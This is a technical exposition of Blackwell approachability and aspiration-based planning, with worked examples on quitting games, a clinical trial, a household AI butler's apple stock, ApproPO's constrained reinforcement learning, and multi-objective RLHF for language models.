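This reaches 1 when 1 − t = e^(ε−1). By then H has grown to e^(ε−1) − ε, and the agent can't recover the loss, because its best payoff against 1 is 0. The loss is at most ε only if e^(ε−1) ≤ 2ε, which requires ε to be about 0.23 or more. Flesch and colleagues give a proof of this kind for discounted payoffs, with a lower bound of 1/(2e), or about 0.18.

A change to one payoff makes the target weakly approachable. Suppose the agent receives 1 instead of 0 when both players pick 1, so that it can earn back earlier losses. With a known horizon of N rounds, it picks 1 in round k with probability (k − 1)/(N − 1). If the opponent quits in round k, the expected total before that round is

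−(k − 1)(N − k + 1)/(N − 1),

and the remaining N − k + 1 rounds add (k − 1)/(N − 1) each. The sum is exactly 0 for every k, and also if the opponent never quits.

This fails without a known horizon. The payoff after quitting eventually dominates the average, so the agent must keep the probability of picking 1 very small in every round. But if it nearly always picks 0 and the opponent never quits, its average stays near −1.

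### Which targets the agent can approach

These examples are instances of general results by Flesch and colleagues. For a closed convex target S, they prove the following exact conditions:

| Who can quit | Notion | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Agent only | Weak, in expectation | For every mixed action q of the opponent, the agent has a reply p with r(p, q) in S. The reply may include quitting actions. |
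| Agent only | Uniform, almost surely | Some quitting action pays in S against every opposing action, or the agent can meet the dual condition without quitting. |
| Opponent only | Uniform, in expectation | For every mixed action q without quitting, the agent has a reply p with r(p, q) in S that also has r(p, j) in S for every quitting action j. |
| Opponent only | Uniform, almost surely | As in the row above, but every single action used in p must pay in S against every quitting action. |

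When only the agent can quit, a convex set is still weakly approachable exactly when it satisfies Blackwell's dual condition, and the opponent can weakly exclude any convex set that does not. There is no comparably simple condition for uniform approachability in expectation, because each chance of quitting changes what the agent needs to achieve if it stays.

When only the opponent can quit, the exact condition applies instead to uniform approachability. It requires the agent to be prepared for the opponent to quit in any round. An agent that knows the horizon can sometimes succeed without meeting this condition, as it did in the modified game by gradually raising the probability of picking 1.

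If both players can quit, weak approachability in expectation has a sufficient condition and a different necessary condition. Both allow for quitting probabilities that are tiny in each round but add up over a long game. The sufficient condition requires the agent to fix its tiny probabilities before the opponent does, while the necessary condition has the opponent fix them first. A target that meets only the necessary condition may or may not be weakly approachable.

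*Weak Approachability of Convex Sets in Absorbing Games* extends both conditions to all absorbing games, a wider class in which whether play is absorbed can depend on the combination of both players' actions. It also shows that the agent can use a strategy with bounded memory. However, the necessary condition still differs from the sufficient one.

Flesch and colleagues also leave open whether every convex set is either weakly approachable or weakly excludable when only the opponent can quit. Their own game with payoff x − y appears to show that the answer is no. Against any fixed strategy of the opponent, an agent that always picks 1 has an expected average of at least 0, and one that always picks 0 has an expected average of at most 0. The agent can therefore get an expected average of exactly 0 by tossing a suitably biased coin at the start to choose between these two plans. This means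 the opponent cannot weakly exclude {0}, but the agent cannot weakly approach it either.

### A decisive step in a single episode

Flesch and colleagues illustrate their model with a clinical trial of two treatments, in which doctors must at some point choose one treatment and prescribe it to all remaining patients. Suppose treatment A cures 80 percent of patients and causes side effects in 30 percent, while treatment B cures 60 percent and causes side effects in 10 percent. The target is to cure at least 70 percent of all patients and cause side effects in at most 20 percent. For simplicity, this example leaves out chance differences between patients.

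If the doctors could switch freely, they would meet the target by alternating between the treatments. If they know there will be 1,000 patients and can choose when to commit, they can also meet it by giving A to the first 500 and B to the rest.

Now suppose they must commit after 100 patients. If they have given each treatment to 50 of them and then toss a fair coin, the possible results are:

| Treatment for the last 900 patients | Cured | Side effects |
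|---|---|---|
| A | 79% | 29% |
| B | 61% | 11% |
| Expected value before the coin toss | 70% | 20% |

The expected result meets the target, but neither possible result does. The coin toss has the same flaw as the mixture of a maximizing and a minimizing policy. The error does not average out over the 900 later patients, because they all receive the treatment determined by the coin toss.

Other ways of treating the first 100 patients don't help. Even if all of them receive A and the rest receive B, only 62 percent recover. If they receive B and the rest receive A, 28 percent have side effects.

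The same calculation applies to any episode with a decisive step. Suppose the step leads to branch k with probability p(k). Then

E[τ] = Σ p(k) · E[τ | k],

P(τ ∈ S) = Σ p(k) · P(τ ∈ S | k).

The expected Total can lie in S even if S is out of reach in every branch. The probability that the realized Total lies in S is at most the total probability of the branches in which S is still within reach. In the trial with a forced commitment, this bound is 0. If the decisive step is an operation that succeeds 90 percent of the time, and failure puts the target out of reach, the bound is 0.9.

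The agent can sometimes avoid the problem by choosing a different decisive action. Suppose a third treatment, C, cures 72 percent of patients and causes side effects in 18 percent. Prescribing C to everyone meets the target for certain. A planner that only has to meet the target in expectation may still toss the coin between A and B, but one that aims to actually meet it with high probability has to choose an option such as C.

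## Repeating episodes and steering their average

In the clinical trial with a forced commitment, a single coin toss decided the treatment of 900 patients, so its error could not average out. But many tasks recur, such as a weekly shopping trip. If each episode has fresh randomness, an agent that satisfies a convex target in expectation in every episode also brings the average of its realized Totals to the target.

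### From one expectation to a long-run average

Let τ₁, …, τ_N be the Totals of N episodes. For each episode k, let e_k be the expected Total given everything that happened in earlier episodes. Suppose that every e_k lies in the closed convex set S and that the variance of τ_k around e_k is at most σ². The errors τ_k − e_k are then uncorrelated, so their variances add up, and the average of the e_k lies in S because S is convex. The average Total τ̄(N) therefore satisfies

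E[ d(τ̄(N), S)² ] ≤ σ²/N.

The distance also tends to zero with probability one, by the strong law of large numbers. It shrinks like 1/√N, as in Blackwell's theorem, but the agent doesn't have to steer the average and can plan each episode as if it were the only one.

The argument relies on a correct model, and repeating episodes does not fix a wrong one. With the less reliable bus from the section on wrong models, the average settles at 1.875 apples instead of 2.5.

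The agent must also randomize again in each episode. For example, an agent can meet a target of 2.5 apples by buying two packs with probability 5/12 and otherwise staying at home. Its average approaches 2.5 if it draws again every week, but stays at 0 or 6 if it draws once and follows that result from then on, even though each week's expected Total was 2.5 before the draw.

Finally, the variance of the Total must stay bounded across episodes. Suppose an agent wins or loses 2^k euros on a fair coin flip in week k. Its expected Total is zero every week, but the typical size of its average Total grows without limit.

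### The household's apple stock

SatisfIA gives the example of a household that eats 21 apples a week and wants to keep about 5 in reserve. Once a week, its AI butler goes shopping. If x_k is the stock just before trip k, the stock before the next trip is

x_{k+1} = x_k + τ_k − 21.

Suppose the stock starts at 5 and each trip misses its aspiration by an independent random error with mean 0 and an assumed standard deviation of 3. If the butler aspires to 21 apples every week, all past errors stay in the stock. After 52 weeks, the standard deviation of the average Total is 3/√52, or about 0.4 apples, while that of the stock is 3 · √52, or about 21.6 apples.

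SatisfIA's household instead sets the aspiration to

e_k = 21 + (5 − x_k).

Substituting this into the equation for the stock gives x_{k+1} = 5 + (τ_k − e_k). Each trip makes up for the previous error, so the stock before a trip differs from 5 only by the latest error.

| Aspiration | Standard deviation of the average Total after 52 weeks | Standard deviation of the stock after 52 weeks | Expected number of weeks that end with a shortage |
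|---|---|---|---|
| Always 21 | 0.42 | 21.6 | 18 |
| 21 + (5 − stock) | 0.06 | 3 | 2.5 |

The last column assumes normally distributed errors and counts a shortage as a negative stock that later purchases make up. Even with feedback, the household occasionally falls short, but usually by only an apple or two.

Feedback also improves the average. The sum of all Totals differs from 52 · 21 only by the last error, because the earlier errors cancel as they do in the diagonal game. SatisfIA accepts a target in expectation for this task because the deviations will probably average out over many weeks. The deviations in Total would do so even with a fixed aspiration, but the stock stays near 5 only because of the feedback.

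The feedback rule is also less sensitive to errors in the model. If each trip brings home 2 apples fewer, on average, than the butler's model predicts, the household loses 104 apples over the year with a fixed aspiration, while with feedback the stock settles around 3. If no trip misses its aspiration by more than M apples, the stock before each trip stays within M of 5, even if an opponent at the market chooses the errors.

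All of this requires each corrected aspiration to be feasible. If the stock is at −1, the butler has to aspire to 27 apples. If the highest feasible expectation is 24, it can aspire to 24 and make up the rest in later weeks. If the highest feasible expectation is 21, it can never make up for a bad trip, although it still cancels every surplus. The expected shortfall below the reserve then grows like √N and reaches about 15 apples after 52 weeks. A large surplus can also push the aspiration below zero, which would require the butler to return or sell apples.

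### Full correction and Blackwell's step

The household's rule requires the agent to cancel the whole accumulated error in the next episode. Blackwell's strategy is less strict. With the target {21}, it requires only an expected Total of at most 21 when the average so far is too high, and at least 21 when it is too low. An agent can meet both requirements by always aspiring to exactly 21, but this lets the stock drift by 21.6 apples in a year.

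The same idea works for several metrics and a convex target set S. After k episodes, the agent can use the aspiration set

(k + 1) · S − (τ₁ + … + τ_k),

which contains exactly those next Totals that would put the new average in S. In the fruit errand, an agent that buys twelve pieces for EUR 11 in the first week should buy eight for at most EUR 9 in the second.

When this set contains no feasible expected Total, the agent can fall back on Blackwell's step. That step requires only a feasible expected Total on the target's side of the hyperplane, however far the average is from the target. The correction then takes many episodes instead of one.

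### Whole episodes as rounds

Steering can make a target reachable on average when no policy guarantees it in one episode. Suppose the bus is the only way to the market, and before each trip an opponent chooses the probability, between 1/2 and 2/3, that it arrives in time. The target is exactly 2.5 apples. No single aspiration at the market meets this target in expectation at both ends of the range (see the section on wrong models). But an aspiration of 3.75 apples at the market gives an expected Total between 1.875 and 2.5, and an aspiration of 5 gives one between 2.5 and 3.33. The agent can aim for 3.75 when its average so far is above 2.5, and for 5 when it is below.

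This is Blackwell's strategy with a whole trip as one round. Every Total is within 3.5 of 2.5, so the proof of his theorem bounds the root-mean-square error of the average by 3.5/√K after K trips, or 0.35 after 100. If the agent aims for 3 and 6 apples instead of 3.75 and 5, each trip is expected to move the sum at least half an apple in the right direction, so the expected size of the accumulated error also stays bounded.

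In general, the agent's action in a round is a policy π for the episode, and the opponent's action is a policy ν. For a steering direction u, the half-space step requires a policy π with

⟨u, E[τ | π, ν]⟩ ≤ h(u) for every ν.

The planner has to control only one score, but against every opponent. It can do so by backward induction, solving a small zero-sum game in each state:

W(s) = min over p of max over j of Σ p(i) · P(s′ | s, i, j) · [ ⟨u, f(s, i, j, s′)⟩ + W(s′) ],

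where the sum runs over the agent's actions i and the next states s′. The step is possible exactly when W(s₀) ≤ h(u). If W(s₀) is strictly smaller, the agent need not minimize the worst-case score, and an aspiration planner can use the remaining freedom for its safety criteria.

The problem is easier if the opponent only selects a task from a known list and the agent sees the task before it plans. The opponent could select the same task every time, which would limit the average to what is feasible in that task. The agent must therefore be able to meet S in expectation in every task on the list. An agent that can do this doesn't need to steer the average, because it can meet S in expectation in every episode.

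**Learning the game while steering.** Yu, Tian and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Algorithms for Multi-Objective Competitive RL*, treat episodes as rounds when the agent does not know the transition probabilities. Every episode has H steps and begins in the same state, so the restart takes the place of the reference state in Mannor and Shimkin's theory. The agent and the opponent act simultaneously, and each of the d payoff components lies between 0 and 1 in every step. Each episode goes as follows:

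1. Reduce the payoff vectors to a single score, using the current steering direction.
2. Compute a minimax policy from the transition frequencies observed so far, with a bonus for rarely tried actions so that the agent explores them.
3. Play the episode and record the opponent's actions, the transitions and the payoffs.
4. Update the average Total and choose the next direction, either by projecting the average on the target or by a gradient step that avoids the projection.

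For n states, A actions of the agent and B actions of the opponent, the distance of the average from an approachable convex target after K episodes is, with high probability, at most of order

√( min{d, n} · d · H⁴ · n · A · B / K ),

up to logarithmic factors. If the opponent can keep the average a distance δ away from the target, the bound grows by δ, and the agent does not have to know δ.

Learning the game can take a very large number of episodes. With two payoff components, seven steps, ten states, three actions for the agent and two for the opponent, the bound falls to 1 after about 576,000 episodes, leaving out constants and logarithms. At one trip a week, that is about 11,000 years. If the agent knows the transition probabilities, Blackwell's bound 2L/√K applies with L = 7√2 and falls to 1 after 392 episodes.

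When there is no opponent, Yu and colleagues improve the factor from H⁴ · n · A · B to H³ · n · A. If d is at most n, this is the best possible dependence on n, A, H and K, up to logarithmic factors. A gap of √d remains between their bound and the best known lower bound.

In the version without an opponent, the agent can also minimize a convex cost of its average Total while approaching the target. This requires that the target set and the set of achievable expected Totals do not merely touch along a common boundary plane. The result does not limit the average cost of individual episodes, which Yu and colleagues describe as hard. The two goals differ in the same way as the utility of the expected return and the expected utility of the return.

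*An Online Multiobjective Policy Gradient for Long-run Average-reward Markov Decision Process* (2025) drops the division into episodes and sets a target for the long-run average reward. It extends approachability-based learning to general state spaces, which may be continuous. It uses an actor-critic algorithm, in which one component learns the policy and another learns, at a different speed, to evaluate it.

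### ApproPO: approachability during training

The rounds of a Blackwell game can also be steps in a calculation. Li, Peng and Zhu (2020), in *Blackwell Online Learning for Markov Decision Processes*, use such a game to plan for an ordinary single reward. In each planning iteration, regret matching updates the policy using a vector of regrets for each state, with one component per action. They prove that the average of the estimated action values converges to the optimal policy's action values.

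*Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues, 2019) applies approachability to training with several measurements, such as distance travelled and collisions with rocks. Its method, ApproPO, searches for a policy whose expected measurements lie in a convex set. For a policy π, let z̄(π) be the expected sum of the measurement vectors over an episode, with the measurement in step i multiplied by γ^i for a discount factor γ < 1.

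ApproPO needs an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm and a way to estimate z̄(π). First assume that the target S is a convex cone. Its distance from a point z is then the largest value of ⟨λ, z⟩ over a set Λ, which consists of all vectors λ of length at most 1 with ⟨λ, s⟩ ≤ 0 for every s in S. ApproPO starts with some λ₁ in Λ and repeats the following steps for t = 1, …, T:

1. Train an agent with the single reward −⟨λ_t, z⟩, which penalizes measurements in the direction λ_t. Call the resulting policy π_t.
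2. Run π_t several times and average the measurements to get an estimate ẑ_t of z̄(π_t).
3. Move λ_t by a small step in the direction ẑ_t, and project the result back on Λ to get λ_{t+1}.

The output is a mixed policy μ that gives each of π₁, …, π_T the same probability. To use μ, one draws a policy before the episode and follows it until the episode ends.

As in Shimkin's construction, a low-regret algorithm proposes the directions, so the average of the measurement vectors approaches the target if the target is feasible. The theorem states that

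d(z̄(μ), S) ≤ D* + (B/(1 − γ) + ε₁)/√T + ε₀ + 2ε₁.

Here D* is the smallest distance that any mixed policy can achieve, B is the largest possible length of a measurement vector, ε₀ is how far each trained policy may fall short of the best reward, and ε₁ is the allowed estimation error. More iterations shrink only the middle term. With B = 1 and γ = 0.99, that term falls to about 0.1 after a million iterations, each of which may involve a training run.

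For a bounded convex target that is not a cone, Miryoosefi and colleagues add an artificial measurement with a constant value κ. Multiplying the enlarged target by all non-negative numbers produces a cone. This conversion multiplies the error bound by 1 + δ. δ can be as small as desired, but a smaller δ requires a larger κ and therefore more iterations.

The theorem limits the distance between the mixture's expected measurements and the target, but a deployed agent follows only one policy from the mixture, so its own result can be far from the target. For example, we can apply the theorem to the market trip without discounting, with the number of apples minus 2.5 as the measurement and {0} as the target. When λ is positive, the reward is higher for fewer apples, so the trained agent stays at home. When λ is negative, it walks to the market and buys two packs. In the long run, λ moves back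 and forth around zero, and the mixture contains these two policies with probabilities 7/12 and 5/12. This is the earlier mixture of the maximizing and minimizing policies, so the agent brings home either 0 or 6 apples in every deployment.

Drawing a new policy for every trip brings the average near 2.5, but using one policy permanently does not. Saving only the last iteration's policy doesn't help either, because the theorem does not cover it.

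The extremes come from maximizing the reward in step 1. Miryoosefi and colleagues present a variant for feasible targets, in which the trained policy only has to reach a reward of at least zero, up to a small error. In the market example, the training step may then return any policy with an expected Total of at most 2.5 apples when λ is positive, and any with at least 2.5 when it is negative. Suppose it returns "take the bus and buy one pack" in the first case and "walk and buy one pack" in the second. Their expected Totals are 2 and 3, so the mixture uses them in equal shares and yields three apples on five out of six trips. However, the training step can still return the extreme policies. The variant can also report that the target is infeasible, and it saves time by reusing earlier policies that already earn enough under a new λ.

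Miryoosefi and colleagues tested the variant in a small grid world where a rover must reach a goal without hitting rocks. An episode ends at the goal, at a rock or after 300 steps, and 5 percent of the time a random action replaces the rover's choice. The discounted probability of hitting a rock had to be at most 0.2, and the reward, which penalizes each step, had to be at least −0.17. They compared ApproPO with RCPO, a method that maximizes the reward subject to the safety limit, and set the reward threshold slightly below RCPO's final result.

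Over 25 runs, ApproPO met the safety limit and reached a reward similar to RCPO's after a similar number of environment steps, about 8,000. In another version, the distribution of visits to the grid's cells also had to lie within a distance of 0.12 of the uniform distribution over the grid's upper-right triangle. RCPO cannot enforce this because it only handles separate limits on individual measurements. ApproPO's visits became more diverse, and its reward stayed similar. But a mixture can meet this requirement with different routes in different episodes, so meeting it does not show that the rover covers much ground in any single episode.

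### Counting learning passes

Dima and colleagues expect their method to need on the order of d learning passes, while ApproPO appears to need up to the order of ε⁻² passes to bring the error below ε.

The figure for ApproPO is the worst-case number of policies that the algorithm trains or reuses, and it follows from the middle term of ApproPO's theorem. The figure for the aspiration planner is the conjectured number of attempts in the search for reference policies. For d = 2 and ε = 0.1, the planner would need about 5 attempts on average, and ApproPO would need up to 100 passes times a constant that may be large.

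Neither figure counts the work done within each pass. A pass of the planner is a backward induction with known probabilities, while a pass of ApproPO may be a whole training run in an unknown environment. If the planner also had to learn its reference values, estimation errors would make its guarantee approximate too.

ApproPO's mixture may contain thousands of policies, but by Carathéodory's theorem some d + 1 of them, mixed with suitable probabilities, give the same expected measurements. Both methods can thus work with d + 1 policies. ApproPO follows one of its policies for the whole episode, whereas the planner only uses the values of its policies to pass on aspirations.

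### Training language models for several groups

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, and the model learns to produce responses they would prefer. *Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) extends RLHF to several objectives, such as harmlessness and helpfulness, and to groups of people who weigh the objectives differently.

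For weights α₁, …, α_m that add up to 1 and an exponent p ≤ 1, a group is satisfied if the vector z of expected rewards lies in

{ z ≥ 0 : (α₁z₁^p + … + α_m z_m^p)^(1/p) ≥ c }.

With p = 1, this requires the weighted average to reach c. Lower values of p make it harder for a good result on one objective to offset a bad result on another, and in the limit p = −∞ every objective must reach c. Each expected reward also includes a penalty if the model departs too far from the original model.

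The algorithm computes the average reward vector over all training iterations so far and finds the direction from that average to the nearest point of the target. It then trains a policy to maximize the sum of rewards weighted by this direction, and repeats. Its final policy is the average of the policies from all iterations.

With several groups, the target can be the intersection of their sets, which Xiong and Singh call consensus. Or the algorithm can minimize a combined measure of the groups' distances from their own sets, with an exponent q ≥ 1 controlling how much the measure emphasizes the largest distances.

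They prove that after T iterations, the final policy's distance from the consensus target exceeds the smallest possible distance by a term of order 1/√T. Learning from a fixed dataset with M comparisons per objective adds a term of order 1/√M. For the combined measure, the iteration term is of order T^(−1/(2q)). Ignoring constants, reducing this term to 0.1 takes 100 iterations for q = 1 and 10,000 for q = 2.

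The iterations in these bounds are training iterations, and the guarantee covers the final policy's average behaviour, not the rewards of a single response. Suppose helpfulness and harmlessness must each reach 0.5, ignoring the penalty, and a model gives a perfectly helpful but harmful answer half the time, with rewards (1, 0), and a harmless but useless one otherwise, with rewards (0, 1). The model meets the target in expectation, even though every response scores 0 on one objective.

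Xiong and Singh introduce their formula as a reward for individual responses, but their target set applies it to expected rewards. For p < 1, the two uses can give widely different results. In the example, with p = ½ and equal weights, the formula gives 0.25 for each response but 0.5 for the expected rewards of (0.5, 0.5).

Their experiments use a more practical algorithm, which the theorems do not cover. It trains one version of the language model LLAMA2-7B for each objective and then combines the versions without further training. It runs for only 7 iterations, averages the directions instead of the reward vectors, and estimates expected rewards from 100 samples. For harmlessness and helpfulness with p = 0.5, they compared it with three other methods under five pairs of weights. Its distance from the target was the smallest each time:

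| Weights for harmlessness and helpfulness | Distance, practical algorithm | Distance, best other method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.229 | 0.555 |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.051 | 0.079 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.015 | 0.078 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.067 | 0.707 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.184 | 1.137 |

These distances also refer to average rewards, as scored by automatic reward models.

Paxton cautions that the convergence guarantee does not apply directly to deployed language models. Blackwell's theorem assumes exact best responses, but developers train neural networks with approximate, learned value estimates. According to Paxton, widely used RLHF systems are not built as approachability algorithms, and establishing similar guarantees for them remains an open problem.
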